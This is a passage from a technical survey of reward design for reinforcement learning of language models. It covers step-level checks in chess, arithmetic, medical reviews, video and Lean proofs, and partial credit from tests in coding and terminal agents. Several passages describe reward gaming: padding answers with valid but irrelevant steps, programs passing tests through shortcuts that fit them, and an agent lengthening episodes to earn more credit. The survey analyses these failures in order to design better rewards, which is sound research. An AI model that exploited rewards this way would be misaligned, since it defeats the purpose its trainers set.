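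The seven checks provide less information than their number suggests. The engine's probability of winning is a fixed function of its advantage in pawns (a three-pawn advantage always converts to 75%), so those two checks largely overlap. The check on the final choice does not use the engine, and a trace can pass it with every number wrong.

The total reward for an episode is

$$R = R_{\text{form}} + R_{\text{acc}} + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{7} w_k r_k,$$

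where $R_{\text{form}}$ rewards a valid output format, $r_k$ is the score on check $k$, the weights $w_k$ add up to 1 and Kim and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1. The accuracy reward $R_{\text{acc}}$ is a separate network's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the chance of winning after the chosen move. The "outcome-only" runs in the comparison use the same graded estimate, so any advantage of VPS comes from the step checks and not from replacing a yes-or-no outcome with a finer one.

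The weights change during training. After each update, the training program refreshes a running average $\mu_k$ of the scores on check $k$ and sets

$$w_k \propto \exp\big((1-\mu_k)/T\big),$$

where the temperature $T$ controls how unequal the weights can become. A minimum weight keeps any check from dropping out. The model soon learned to recognise when a move gives check, so the weight of that claim fell from 1/7 to the minimum of 0.05 within 20 updates. The weight on the continuation rose to 0.24, the highest of the seven.

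But the average training score for continuations stayed below 0.05 throughout, so nearly a quarter of the weight went to a check the model almost never passed. A large remaining error can mean that a skill is ready to be learned or out of reach, and the formula doesn't distinguish between the two. Compared with fixed weights, the changing weights helped only modestly after fine-tuning on 10,000 traces. After fine-tuning on a million, when the model knew more chess, they reduced the average error in the probability of winning from 22.0 to 18.7 percentage points.

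For Qwen3-8B with the 10,000 traces, the main results were:

| Measure on test positions | Fine-tuning only | Then outcome-only GRPO | Then VPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the best move | 0.212 | 0.534 | 0.536 |
| Error in the probability of winning | 0.310 | 0.452 | 0.218 |
| Overlap with the engine's continuation | 0.323 | 0.183 | 0.376 |
| Final choice consistent with the trace | 0.961 | 0.721 | 0.978 |
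| Different moves analysed | 2.19 | 1.65 | 3.10 |

The step checks did not change how often the model found the best move, but they greatly improved the trace, which outcome-only training had made worse on every measure in the table. With a second model, a Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason, outcome-only training cut consistency from 0.978 to 0.312, while VPS raised it to 0.985.

These figures overstate how often the outcome-only models wrote something false, because a missing probability counts as an error of 100 percentage points, even though omitting a number is less serious than inventing one. After outcome-only training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had an error of exactly 1.0 and a consistency of 0.0, the same scores a model would get if it stopped writing probabilities.

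VPS also had an advantage in this comparison because its reward included most of the measures being compared. In a more independent test, the researchers altered the probabilities in finished traces so that the moves ranked differently, and let the model choose again. The VPS model changed its choice in 93.6% of positions, compared with 41.5% for the outcome-only model. So VPS produced traces that the model used, which is what causal importance measures.

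VPS added little computation to training because the researchers had already run Stockfish on every position, which reduced most checks to comparisons with stored values. On four H100 processors, one update took about 630 seconds with VPS and 610 without.

### Arithmetic

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment on GSM8K word problems with a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. One check evaluated each written calculation, and another compared the final answer with the result reached in the working.

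| Training | Correct answers | Correct calculations | Answer matches the working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 44.6% | 63.8% | 82.1% |
| Then outcome-only GRPO | 76.0% | 65.8% | 62.1% |
| Then VPS | 76.3% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

The outcome-only model got three-quarters of its answers right, even though a third of its written calculations were wrong. Yu and colleagues found a similar mismatch between answers and working in their puzzles. VPS corrected the mismatch, and again the accuracy of the answers hardly changed.

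The researchers also tried each check alone. Rewarding correct calculations left consistency at 81.7%, about the same as after fine-tuning. Rewarding consistency raised the share of correct calculations to 86.3%, even though that reward didn't check calculations. A plausible explanation is that when the final answer has to match the working, errors in the working lead to wrong answers, which the outcome reward discourages.

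### Where the references come from

Arithmetic supplies the right result for any calculation, and a chess engine can evaluate any position. Most subjects have nothing like this, so someone has to provide a reference for each step. Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Verification*, work on medical reviews, which combine the results of many clinical trials. Reviewers first rate each trial's risk of bias as low, moderate or high, and published guidelines reduce part of this judgement to a decision tree. For bias from randomisation, the questions are:

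- Does the paper report how it assigned patients to groups? If not, the risk is moderate.
- Was the method random? If not, the risk is high.
- Could anyone have predicted the sequence? If so, the risk is moderate.
- Do the groups show signs of an imbalance at the start? If so, the risk is high, and otherwise it is low.

The model answers these questions in order. At each step $t$, it earns credit for asking the right question and for giving the right answer:

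$$R = \sum_{t} \big( w^{n}_t s^{n}_t + w^{l}_t s^{l}_t \big) + r_{\text{label}}.$$

Here $s^{n}_t$ scores the choice of question, $s^{l}_t$ scores the answer, the $w$ terms are fixed weights, and $r_{\text{label}}$ rewards the right final rating. If a model misjudges whether the sequence was predictable but still correctly rates the trial as low-risk, it gets full marks under an outcome reward but loses credit under this one.

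The tree consists of rules, but answering its questions requires reading a paper of around 13,000 tokens. Pronesti and colleagues had a large language model, Llama 3.1 405B, write the reference answers, and people then checked the quality of the annotations. The resulting verifier is deterministic, but it is only as accurate as those references, so where Llama misread a paper, the verifier penalises a correct step every time.

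With these rewards, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model achieved F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) up to 6.5% higher than with outcome rewards alone. Step scores from learned judges also helped, but less. The paper includes a proof that GRPO gives correct reasoning a positive advantage on average, assuming that correct reasoning earns a higher average reward than incorrect reasoning. Since the advantage is the reward minus the group's average, the result follows almost directly from that assumption.

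Existing data can sometimes provide references without a model's help. *VIDEOVERA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses video collections that people had already annotated with the times of actions, the positions of objects and the path of the camera. A script turns these annotations into multiple-choice questions, their answers and the intermediate steps. For a question about a route, the steps are the movements and turns in order.

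The step reward is $2K/(N+M)$, where $M$ is the number of reference steps, $N$ is the number the model wrote, and $K$ is the length of the longest sequence of steps that appears in both in the same order. If the reference is forward, left, forward, right and the model writes forward, left, right, then $K = 3$ and the reward is 6/7. Missing, extra and misordered steps all lower the reward.

After training on about 25,000 questions with step rewards added to outcome rewards, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model answered 55.8% of test questions correctly, compared with 52.3% with outcome rewards alone. The share of perfect step sequences rose only from 23.0% to 24.5%. With a quarter of the training data, adding step rewards raised accuracy only from 51.2% to 51.6%.

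Step checks improved the final answers in the medical and video work but not in chess or arithmetic. One possible reason is that the medical and video tasks have only a few possible answers. A model that guesses among three risk ratings is often right, and an outcome reward then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the guess. Step checks distinguish these lucky guesses from sound answers. Lucky guesses are much rarer when the answer is a number or one of 27 chess moves.

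### Proofs that a machine can check

Formal proof avoids the need for reference steps. A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, and Lean is one of the most widely used. It accepts any valid sequence of steps from the premises to the conclusion. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies Lean to logic problems in ordinary language, in which the model has to decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

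In one problem, a man called Elian appreciates culture and is sophisticated. Anyone who appreciates culture travels extensively, and anyone who travels extensively becomes experienced. If Elian is experienced, he cannot both lack refinement and be sophisticated. He either lacks refinement or has good taste, and he cannot have both good taste and bad taste. Does he have bad taste?

Before training, a language model translates the premises into Lean and the question into a formal proposition $P$. The model in training then writes three sections, which argue for $P$, for its negation $\neg P$, and that neither follows from the premises. The sections for $P$ and $\neg P$ can include formal proofs, which Lean checks. In Elian's case, only a proof of $\neg P$ can succeed.

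Each section gets its own reward, based on whether its verdict matches the known answer, whether Lean accepts its proof, and whether the verdict, proof and final answer are consistent. The section that argues for "unknown" has no proof to check. The training program compares each section's reward with the rewards for the same section in the other attempts, and applies that advantage only to the section's tokens. All tokens also share the usual advantage from the final answer.

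The results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over six benchmarks, separate the contributions:

| Set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Problems without the Lean translation | 80.70% |
| Problems with the Lean translation | 90.00% |
| Translation and GRPO with random rewards | 91.94% |
| Translation and GRPO with outcome rewards | 92.70% |
| Translation and GRPO with outcome and section rewards | 93.67% |
| The same, with proof repair during the test | 96.53% |

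Chen and colleagues report gains of 1.83 to 6.39 points over the best competing method, depending on the model. Those gains include proof repair, which gives the model Lean's error messages and up to three more tries at each failed proof. The section rewards alone added 0.97 points, or about 16 of the 1,700 test questions. That is a small difference in an experiment where random rewards produced 72% of the improvement that outcome rewards did. It is also unclear how much of the 0.97 points came from Lean, because part of each section's reward depends only on the known answer.

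The section rewards helped only when the training program applied them to the right text. When it spread them over the whole response, accuracy fell to 90.76%, lower than with outcome rewards alone.

### Locating the first error in a proof

The rewards in this section give one verdict per proof, but Lean can also give feedback on individual steps. A Lean proof usually consists of tactics, commands that each change what remains to be proved. The proof about Elian first derives that he is experienced, then that he does not lack refinement, then that he has good taste, and finally that he cannot have bad taste. Suppose a policy gets the first step right but cites the wrong premise in the second. Lean runs the tactics in order, accepts the first, and reports an error at the second, giving the line and column and the goal that remains open. A training program can match that position to the tokens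 the policy wrote there.

When a Lean proof fails, the tactics before the first error are still valid, so they can receive credit. The tactic that caused the error is penalized. Later tactics are harder to score because they may depend on a fact that was never proved. Lean can sometimes continue by assuming that fact, but a later tactic may then fail only because of the first error, or pass only because of the assumption.

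The cautious choice is to leave everything after the first error unscored. A harsher choice is to penalise all of it, which gives more tokens a signal but also penalises any sound steps among them. Under either rule, an attempt that fails at its last tactic can score better than one that fails at its first, so a group of attempts can produce a training update even when all of them fail.

If every tactic runs but part of the goal remains unproved, Lean reports an incomplete proof. The policy has left out a step, but none of the tactics it wrote is faulty. A reward has to treat this case separately, because assigning the error to the last tactic would penalise a valid step.

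In Chen and colleagues' repair stage, the model revised failed proofs in response to these error reports, and the share of proofs that Lean accepted rose from 42.3% to 76.4%. This suggests that the reports contain useful information, although extra tries alone would probably have produced some of the rise.

### Contracts between steps

Ordinary software uses types and contracts, which give weaker guarantees than formal proof. A type describes what kind of data a step accepts and returns, such as a list of tasks or a piece of code. A contract adds conditions that the output must satisfy. For example, if a step puts tasks in order, its output must contain every task exactly once and place each task after those it depends on. A program can check both conditions by comparing the output with the input, without knowing the correct order.

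*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, 2026) uses contracts to build programs around a language model whose weights never change. The method, PLVR, has ten basic operations, each with a type and a contract. Six of them include small or medium-sized fine-tuned models. One splits a request into tasks, and another matches a task to a software function and fills in its inputs.

PLVR builds a program backwards from the output it needs. If the output is a list of function calls, the last layer can apply the matching operation to each item in a list of tasks, so the layer before it must produce that list. The operation that splits a request can do this using only text, which is available from the start. Bhat calls this symbolic backpropagation because each layer's input type determines what the previous layer must supply, much as gradients pass backwards through a neural network. The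 search runs the candidate programs on examples and keeps those with the best final results. A failed contract identifies the operation responsible, and that operation's model can then be trained further.

With GPT-OSS-20B as the base model, the reported average score on a coding benchmark and three customer-service benchmarks rose from 33.2% to 78.4%. These results do not establish that contracts are better than outcome rewards. The reinforcement-learning models in the comparison are published ones that started from other base models. PLVR also uses extra models, including a fine-tuned one with 27 billion parameters. In the one program that Bhat prints in full, the operation that uses this model writes the code. That could explain why a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model went from 28.7% to 83.8% on the coding benchmark, and why very different base models all ended between 77% and 85%.

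In a more informative comparison, Bhat replaced the guided search with random choices among programs with matching types. The median random program solved 17.5% of the examples, compared with 65.6% for the guided search, and at least a quarter of the random programs solved none. Bhat estimates that about $10^{27}$ four-layer programs have matching types. Matching types excludes programs that cannot run, but most of the remaining programs are useless, and only the final results show which ones work.

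### Limits of step checks

Every check on validity has the same problem. `2 + 2 = 4` is a correct calculation in any solution, and Lean accepts a tactic that derives an irrelevant fact. In the ticket problem, `12 + 4 = 16` is correct arithmetic but the wrong operation, so a program that only evaluates calculations gives it full credit. If a reward adds up the valid steps, the policy can pad its solutions, as it did in Gernitis's experiment.

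The methods above limit this padding in different ways. Pronesti and colleagues fix the sequence of questions in advance. Ma and colleagues lower their video reward with every extra step, and VPS caps the reward for the trace by making the weights add up to 1. None of these designs measures whether a step helps. Singh and colleagues measure this by sampling continuations, but that takes far more compute than applying a rule and doesn't show whether the step is true.

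A fixed format can also exclude good methods. A strong chess player dismisses many moves at a glance, but VPS gives zero for any required number that a trace leaves out. The video checks accept only the route in the annotations, even if another would reach the same place. Habits learned from the format can also hurt performance on other tasks. On TOMATO, a separate test of how models perceive motion, the model trained with step rewards scored 35.8%, against 38.5% for the outcome-only model. The step-reward model tended to split a single movement into several, for example answering "right, then left" when the correct answer was "left". On 79 questions about simple movements by people, it got 17 right, while the outcome-only model got 33.

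Formal proof does not prescribe a method, but it requires a faithful translation of the problem. If the Lean version of a premise differs from the original sentence, a proof can pass even though its conclusion is wrong for the original problem. Failure to find a proof is weak evidence. Chen and colleagues point out that failing to prove either a statement or its negation does not establish that the answer is "unknown".

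Many subjects have neither a rule nor a reference for checking intermediate steps. No program can decide whether a paragraph of a legal argument is persuasive or whether a summary has picked out the right points, and Bhat excludes summarisation and open-ended writing from the method. Even in mathematics, which suits programs, the choice of approach usually matters more than any single calculation and is much harder to check. For such steps, a trainer has to rely on people or a learned judge.

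## Giving partial credit for tests passed

Many tasks come with several tests of the finished result, so a trainer can give partial credit without checking any intermediate step. The `median` example compared an all-or-nothing reward with the fraction of tests passed, which is $P/T$ if an answer passes $P$ of a task's $T$ tests. A third option is to reward the number of tests passed, divided by a constant $S$ that is the same for every task, which gives $P/S$.

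The choice between all-or-nothing and fraction changes which answers the update favours. If a task has five tests and four attempts pass 5, 4, 0 and 0 of them, GRPO computes these advantages:

| Tests passed | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage | Fraction passed | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 1.73 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 4 of 5 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.8 | 0.77 |
| 0 of 5 (two attempts) | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.99 |

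The fraction reward makes the second answer more likely, while the all-or-nothing reward makes it less likely. Partial credit helps if that answer needs only a small fix, but hurts if it is based on a wrong idea that happens to pass four tests.

Under GRPO, it makes no difference whether the reward is the fraction of tests passed or the number passed. All attempts in a group have the same $T$, and dividing every reward by the same constant leaves the advantages unchanged. The choice matters when the training method preserves the size of the reward, as PPO with a critic can. If the reward is the fraction, one more passed test is worth 0.25 on a four-test task and 0.05 on a 20-test task. If the reward is the number passed divided by $S = 20$, one more passed test is worth 0.05 on both, so tasks with many tests have more influence on training.

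### A controlled comparison on programming problems

In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the all-or-nothing reward with a reward equal to the fraction of tests passed, keeping everything else the same. They trained three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters on about 3,500 competitive-programming problems. Each run had 768 updates, with 16 attempts at each of 64 problems per update. They trained all three models with GRPO and also trained one with RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which subtracts the average reward of the other attempts in the group but does not divide by the standard deviation.

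The table gives results on 403 test problems. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes every test.

| Model and method | pass@1, all-or-nothing | pass@1, fraction | pass@16, all-or-nothing | pass@16, fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
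| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

With the DeepSeek model and GRPO, the run with the fraction reward did better early in training, but the all-or-nothing run caught up. By the end, the two runs had the same outcome on 97% of the training problems, counting a problem as solved if any of the 16 attempts succeeded. Partial credit had therefore helped the model solve almost no problems that it couldn't solve with the all-or-nothing reward.

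The evidence that partial credit did harm is weaker. Pass@16 was about two points lower with partial credit in all four comparisons, but two points is only eight problems. In the DeepSeek runs with GRPO, 15 test problems were solved only after all-or-nothing training and 8 only after partial-credit training. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

The early lead was much smaller under RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation amplifies partial passes. If four attempts pass 10, 10, 10 and 11 of 20 tests, GRPO gives them the same advantages as three complete failures and one complete success. RLOO gives the best attempt an advantage of 0.05 in the first case and 1 in the second.

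Many programs in the training data passed some tests but not all, so the lack of lasting benefit can't be explained by the fraction adding little information. Among the groups with at least two different rewards, 77.5% had three or more, and 47.2% of the attempts in those groups scored strictly between 0 and 1.

### Misleading pass rates and cancelling updates

Li and colleagues looked instead at the direction of the updates. They took an early checkpoint from a run with the fraction reward and found 392 problems on which every attempt in the group had failed at least one test. For each problem, they obtained a correct program $y_{\text{full}}$ from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. They then applied one small GRPO update to the weights, from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, and measured

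$$\Delta = \log \pi_{\theta'}(y_{\text{full}} \mid x) - \log \pi_{\theta}(y_{\text{full}} \mid x).$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that the update made the correct program more likely. When every attempt in the group was only partly correct, $\Delta$ was close to zero with partial credit. It would have been exactly zero with the all-or-nothing reward, so partial credit was hardly better than no update on the problems where it was supposed to help most. When the researchers added a reworded version of the correct program to the group, $\Delta$ became clearly positive under either reward.

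That last comparison somewhat favors the groups with a correct program, because training on a reworded version of a program makes the original more likely. The measurement also tracks only one correct program per problem, and an update could make other correct programs more likely without changing the probability of that one. Even so, the updates from single attempts explain why the group's total was so small. Some raised the probability of the correct program and others in the same group lowered it, so the effects largely cancelled.

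In one problem in the study, programs must produce a grid in which each entry is the product of all the other entries in the original, modulo 12,345. One program multiplied all the entries together and then divided by each one. It passed 84% of the tests, but it runs out of time when the product becomes too large. Another program used a more promising approach but passed fewer tests because of a logical error. The fraction reward was therefore higher for the first program, even though it would have to be rewritten and the second could be repaired.

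To estimate how common this is, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the correct one. They called a program helpful if it was close to the correct solution and a small patch could plausibly fix it. They called it harmful if it used a different core algorithm, was too slow, or relied on a shortcut that fitted the tests. Of the 392 problems, 318 had both helpful and harmful programs. In 36.5% of those 318, the best-scoring harmful program passed more tests than the best-scoring helpful one. In 57.4% of all 392, at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while at least one helpful program had a negative one.

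The first figure stayed between 28.8% and 37.4% when the researchers changed the judge's instructions and tried GPT-5.4 as the judge. The second fell as low as 21.5%, so the true frequency of these conflicts is uncertain. The 36.5% also means that in nearly two-thirds of cases, the pass rate scored a helpful program at least as high as the best harmful one. The pass rate was still so noisy that the average update made little progress.

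Li and colleagues tried two modifications on the DeepSeek model with GRPO. One gave more weight to difficult tests, with difficulty estimated from the pass rates of two stronger models and the DeepSeek model itself. It reached 40.4% on pass@1 and 55.3% on pass@16, no better than the plain fraction. Few programs pass a difficult test, but those that do don't necessarily have the right approach. The other used the fraction for the first 256 updates and the all-or-nothing reward for the remaining 512. It reached 40.6% and 57.8%, almost exactly the same as all-or-nothing training throughout. The faster start brought no lasting gain because the all-or-nothing run had enough time to catch up.

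### Counting passed checks in a terminal agent

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, report much better results with partial credit. Their agent is a Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters, of which 10 billion are active for each token. It works in a Linux terminal on tasks such as finding a faulty commit, repairing the fault and rebuilding the software. Each task's verifier makes several separate checks, called assertions, on the result. The reward is

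$$r = \frac{P}{20},$$

where $P$ is the number of assertions that pass.

Yang and colleagues reward the number of assertions passed rather than the fraction because their tasks differ greatly in size. If they used the fraction, an agent that passed 10 of 20 assertions on a hard task and 2 of 4 on an easy one would get 0.5 for each, although the first result may have taken far more work. Under their reward, it gets 0.5 and 0.1. Rewarding the number makes sense only if an assertion represents about the same amount of work in every task. The team designed its tasks to meet this condition but says they do so only approximately.

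The divisor stays at 20 throughout training. This is near the 90th percentile of the number of assertions per task, which has a median of 4 and a maximum of about 35. Dividing by the largest count in each batch would change the reward for the same result from one update to the next, and the critic would have to predict values whose scale kept changing.

Under this scale, a complete solution to a task with four assertions earns 0.2, less than half of what the agent gets for passing half the assertions in a task with 20. Passing the last assertion earns no more than passing the first, even though only the last one completes the task. If a verifier produces no itemised report, the reward is 1 for a solved task and 0 otherwise, so a solved four-assertion task earns five times as much without a report as with one. In a sample of the tasks, 7% lacked such reports.

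Each update used one attempt at each of 512 tasks, so the baseline came from PPO's critic instead of a group of attempts at the same task. The agent started from a fine-tuned checkpoint that solved 49.4% of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 terminal tasks. It reached 56.2% after 10 updates, stayed near that level until update 60, and reached 64.0% at update 110. The average training reward had stopped rising around update 50. A reward that counts passed assertions gives no extra credit for completing a task, so it can stay flat while the agent completes more tasks.

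An earlier run with an all-or-nothing reward reached only 47.2%, but the two runs differed in much more than the reward:

| Reward | Starting model | Training tasks | Critic at the start | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | Base model, 43.8% | A public set with pass-or-fail verifiers | Untrained | 47.2% |
| Assertions passed / 20 | Fine-tuned model, 49.4% | 38,000 synthetic tasks | Pretrained | 59.9% |
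| Assertions passed / 20 | Fine-tuned model, 49.4% | 15,000 screened synthetic tasks | Pretrained | 64.0% |

The untrained critic was a serious handicap, because subtracting its predictions made the advantages noisier in 30 of the 58 logged updates. The runs also differed in whether they used a technique that keeps the model's internal routing the same during sampling and training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no all-or-nothing run that differs from the main run only in its reward. Their results show that training with a count of assertions can work well, but not how much of the gain came from the count.

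In experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, counting assertions also made the number of turns per episode grow without control, because longer episodes gave the agent more chances to pass another assertion. Episodes grew past 50 turns even with an additive penalty on length. Yang and colleagues mention two failed variants of the reward but describe only the penalty's failure. The other variant they define is an earlier reward that gave 1 for a solved task and otherwise 0.4 times the fraction passed. They kept it for comparison but report no results for it.

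In the main run, which had no length penalty, episodes grew from about 10 turns to 21 and then levelled off. But longer episodes are not always a response to the reward. In one of the team's runs, nearly all attempts to summarise the agent's history failed because of a configuration error. The agent forgot what it had done and repeated finished work, and the average episode grew from 22 turns to 30.

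### What could explain the difference

Only Li and colleagues isolated the effect of the reward, so the two studies do not strictly contradict each other. They also differ in ways that could make partial credit more useful for a terminal agent.

One is how often the model succeeds. For a pass rate $p$ and a group of $n$ attempts, the probability that the group contains both successes and failures, as GRPO needs under an all-or-nothing reward, is

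$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n.$$

With 16 attempts per group, as in the programming study, a problem that the model solves 5% of the time gives an update in 56% of groups. Many of the terminal tasks were too hard for the model to complete at first, and it attempted each one only once per update.

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, argue that the remedy is to make more attempts. At a pass rate of 5%, raising $n$ from 8 to 32 increases the probability of a useful group from 34% to 81%. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates simulated everyday apps by writing code. With an all-or-nothing reward and groups of 32, the model completed 79.5% of the standard test tasks. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed instead lowered the score by 1.8 points, and cutting the group size to 8 lowered it by 16.4.

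Each variant had only one run, so 1.8 points may be noise. The run with groups of 8 also had a quarter as many episodes in total, which accounts for an unknown part of its drop in score. Pu and colleagues tried rewarding the fraction of tests passed only with groups of 32, where all-or-nothing rewards already work well. Trying it with groups of 8 would best test the case for partial credit.

More attempts also take a lot of sandbox time when episodes are long, and one batch of terminal episodes took hundreds of hours. Long tasks give an agent more ways to lose all its credit, too. According to *SWE-Master* (2026), a report on training software-engineering agents, in some episodes early in training the agent made partial progress but got stuck writing and revising tests and never submitted an answer. An all-or-nothing reward gave these episodes zero, the average reward fell, and training eventually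 collapsed.

The critic is another possible explanation. Yang and colleagues tried GRPO with the same reward and scored 51.7% at both update 10 and update 20, while PPO had reached 56.2% by update 10. Under GRPO, rewarding the number of tests passed is equivalent to rewarding the fraction, so this run is the closest to the programming study. But 20 updates are too few to show whether the critic is the explanation, and a critic does not correct misleading tests. A program with the wrong approach still gets a positive advantage if it passes more tests than the critic predicted.

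Training with partial credit can also produce large gains without a critic. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 expert-written tasks, using groups of eight attempts and a reward that depended on the fraction of requested checks passed. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 67.4% to 82.0%, a gain of 14.6 points, the same as T1's. This study had no all-or-nothing run for comparison either, so we don't know how much the partial credit contributed. But the result makes it unlikely that T1's gain required a critic or a reward based on the number of checks passed rather than the fraction.

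In competitive programming, the tests usually run one function on many inputs, and a poor algorithm can pass every test with a small input. In terminal tasks, each check can cover a different piece of work. For example, one task in Terminal-Bench is to build an old version of the POV-Ray graphics program. The task's verifier checks that the right source files are present, that the compiled program is in the right place, and that it renders a scene correctly. An agent that passes the first check has done something it needs for the other two.

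### How the choice of tests changes the reward

The best evidence that the tests matter comes from Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, who varied how the reward counts tests while the model, tasks and optimiser stayed the same. Their agent, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, repairs real Python repositories. With the plain fraction passed, training collapsed early. The researchers identify three faults in the fraction:

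- Several tests may cover the same behaviour and fail together, so that behaviour counts several times.
- Most tests in a repository are regression tests, which already pass and only check that a change has not broken anything. Few test the requested change.
- Easy tests outnumber hard ones, so an answer can score highly without passing any hard test.

The second fault made the agent overly cautious. The average penalty for breaking something was 3.71 times the average reward for making progress, and 58.3% of the positive advantages went to changes that did not change the pass rate.

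CodeLift puts all tests with identical results across the group's attempts into one test group. It also merges attempts with identical results. For each test group $g$, it computes $d_g$, the share of distinct attempts that fail it, and sets the weight to

$$w_g = \frac{d_g}{\sum_h d_h}.$$

Suppose a repository has six regression tests, three tests for a new feature X, and one test for a new feature Y. One attempt changes nothing of substance, one adds X, one adds Y, and one breaks the program so that every test fails. The failure shares are 1/4 for the regression tests and 3/4 for each feature, so the weights are 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7.

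| Attempt | Fraction passed | Compared with the average of 0.55 | CodeLift score | Compared with the average of 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 0.6 | Above | 0.14 | Below |
| Adds X | 0.9 | Above | 0.57 | Above |
| Adds Y | 0.7 | Above | 0.57 | Above |
| Breaks the program | 0 | Below | 0 | Below |

With the plain fraction of tests passed as the reward, the attempt that changes nothing gets a positive advantage. CodeLift gives it a negative one and gives equal credit for the two features, even though X has three times as many tests. A test's weight drops to zero once every attempt passes it, so the reward shifts towards harder tests as the agent improves.

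The full method also scores the repository as it stood each time the agent ran its own tests, and adjusts the credit for the actions that led to that point. The main results on two sets of real software issues were:

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified, pass@1 | SWE-bench Pro (Python), pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.0% | 12.2% |
| All-or-nothing | 34.6% | 16.5% |
| Harmonic mean of the pass rates for regression tests and new behaviour | 34.5% | 16.9% |
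| CodeLift, final result only | 35.8% | 19.9% |
| CodeLift, with intermediate states | 38.3% | 20.2% |

Balancing regression tests against tests of new behaviour prevented the collapse but did no better than the all-or-nothing reward, which is consistent with the programming study. Grouping and reweighting the tests added 1.2 points on SWE-bench Verified and 3.3 on the harder SWE-bench Pro. Most of the gain on Verified came from scoring the intermediate states. Counting tests better therefore makes partial credit worthwhile here, but the improvement from this alone is modest.

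### Writing tests that mark real progress

These results suggest that a reward should count requirements instead of tests. Mehta and colleagues describe a task with 20 requirements on which the untrained model did nearly everything correctly, but defined two functions in the wrong place. That one mistake caused 16 of the 137 tests for the new behaviour to fail. If the trainer knows which tests belong to which requirement, it can give each requirement an equal share of the credit. Otherwise, it can group tests by their results, as CodeLift does, though unrelated tests may have identical results across eight attempts by chance.

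Regression tests need separate treatment. Mehta and colleagues use them as a gate:

$$R = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{N}\displaystyle\sum_{j=1}^{N} F_j & \text{if every regression test passes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $F_j$ is the score on requested check $j$ and $N$ is the number of such checks. An attempt that passes 3 of 12 requested checks earns 0.25. One that passes all 12 but breaks one of 100 existing behaviours earns nothing, so the policy cannot trade old features for new ones. The gate suits a model that rarely breaks things. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of new features for existing software, 84% of the untrained model's failed attempts passed every regression test. For a weaker model that usually breaks something, the gate would bring back the all-fail groups that partial credit was meant to avoid.

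A test should also be hard to pass with the wrong approach. In the grid problem, most tests used inputs small enough for the slow program to handle, and adding more small cases would only raise its score. A trainer could instead reserve a share of the credit for correct results on large inputs, or withhold most of the credit until an answer passes at least one large case.

Early stages of a task deserve credit only if they are hard for the current model. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) proposes a reward for generated programs that rises to 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without an error and 0.6 for printing any output. The tests determine only the remaining 0.4. This can help a model whose programs often crash or print nothing, but a program that prints one meaningless character earns 0.6. Under GRPO, this 0.6 cancels out once every attempt in a group prints something, because GRPO subtracts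 the group's mean reward. With a critic and one attempt per task, it cancels only to the extent that the critic has learned to predict it.

The choice between rewarding the fraction of tests passed and the number passed matters most in that second setting. The fraction gives every task the same maximum reward, so it is the safer default if the number of tests is arbitrary. The number passed suits tasks whose designers have matched the number of checks to the amount of work, as the T1 team tried to do. In either case, a bonus for passing every test keeps the reward for a finished task clearly higher than the reward for a nearly finished one.

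A trainer can check the tests before relying on them. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), a paper on synthetic websites for training agents, collects episodes from partly trained models and measures how often an episode with a progress score above 0.8 still fails:

$$\text{HPF} = \Pr(\text{failure} \mid \text{progress} > 0.8).$$

A high value can mean that the score is easy to inflate or that the model is close to success. On DeepSWE, the untrained Kimi model succeeded in 30 attempts and failed in 83, and about 49 of the failures passed at least 80% of the tests for the new behaviour. That gives a value of roughly 62%, but many of those failures lacked only one or two requirements. To tell the two cases apart, a trainer could take failed attempts with high and low scores, allow each the same number of repairs, and see whether the high-scoring ones succeed more often.

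## Turning an instruction into a list of checkable constraints

Programming tasks usually come with tests. Most other requests don't, but they often state conditions that an answer can meet or miss. Suppose a user writes, "Explain to patients why antibiotics don't cure a cold. Use three paragraphs, stay under 200 words, cite two sources and avoid jargon." A trainer can turn this into a list of checks and reward each answer for the ones it passes. Researchers call the list a checklist or a rubric. "Rubric" usually implies that the items have weights and that a language model does at least some of the judging.

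### From the request to the list

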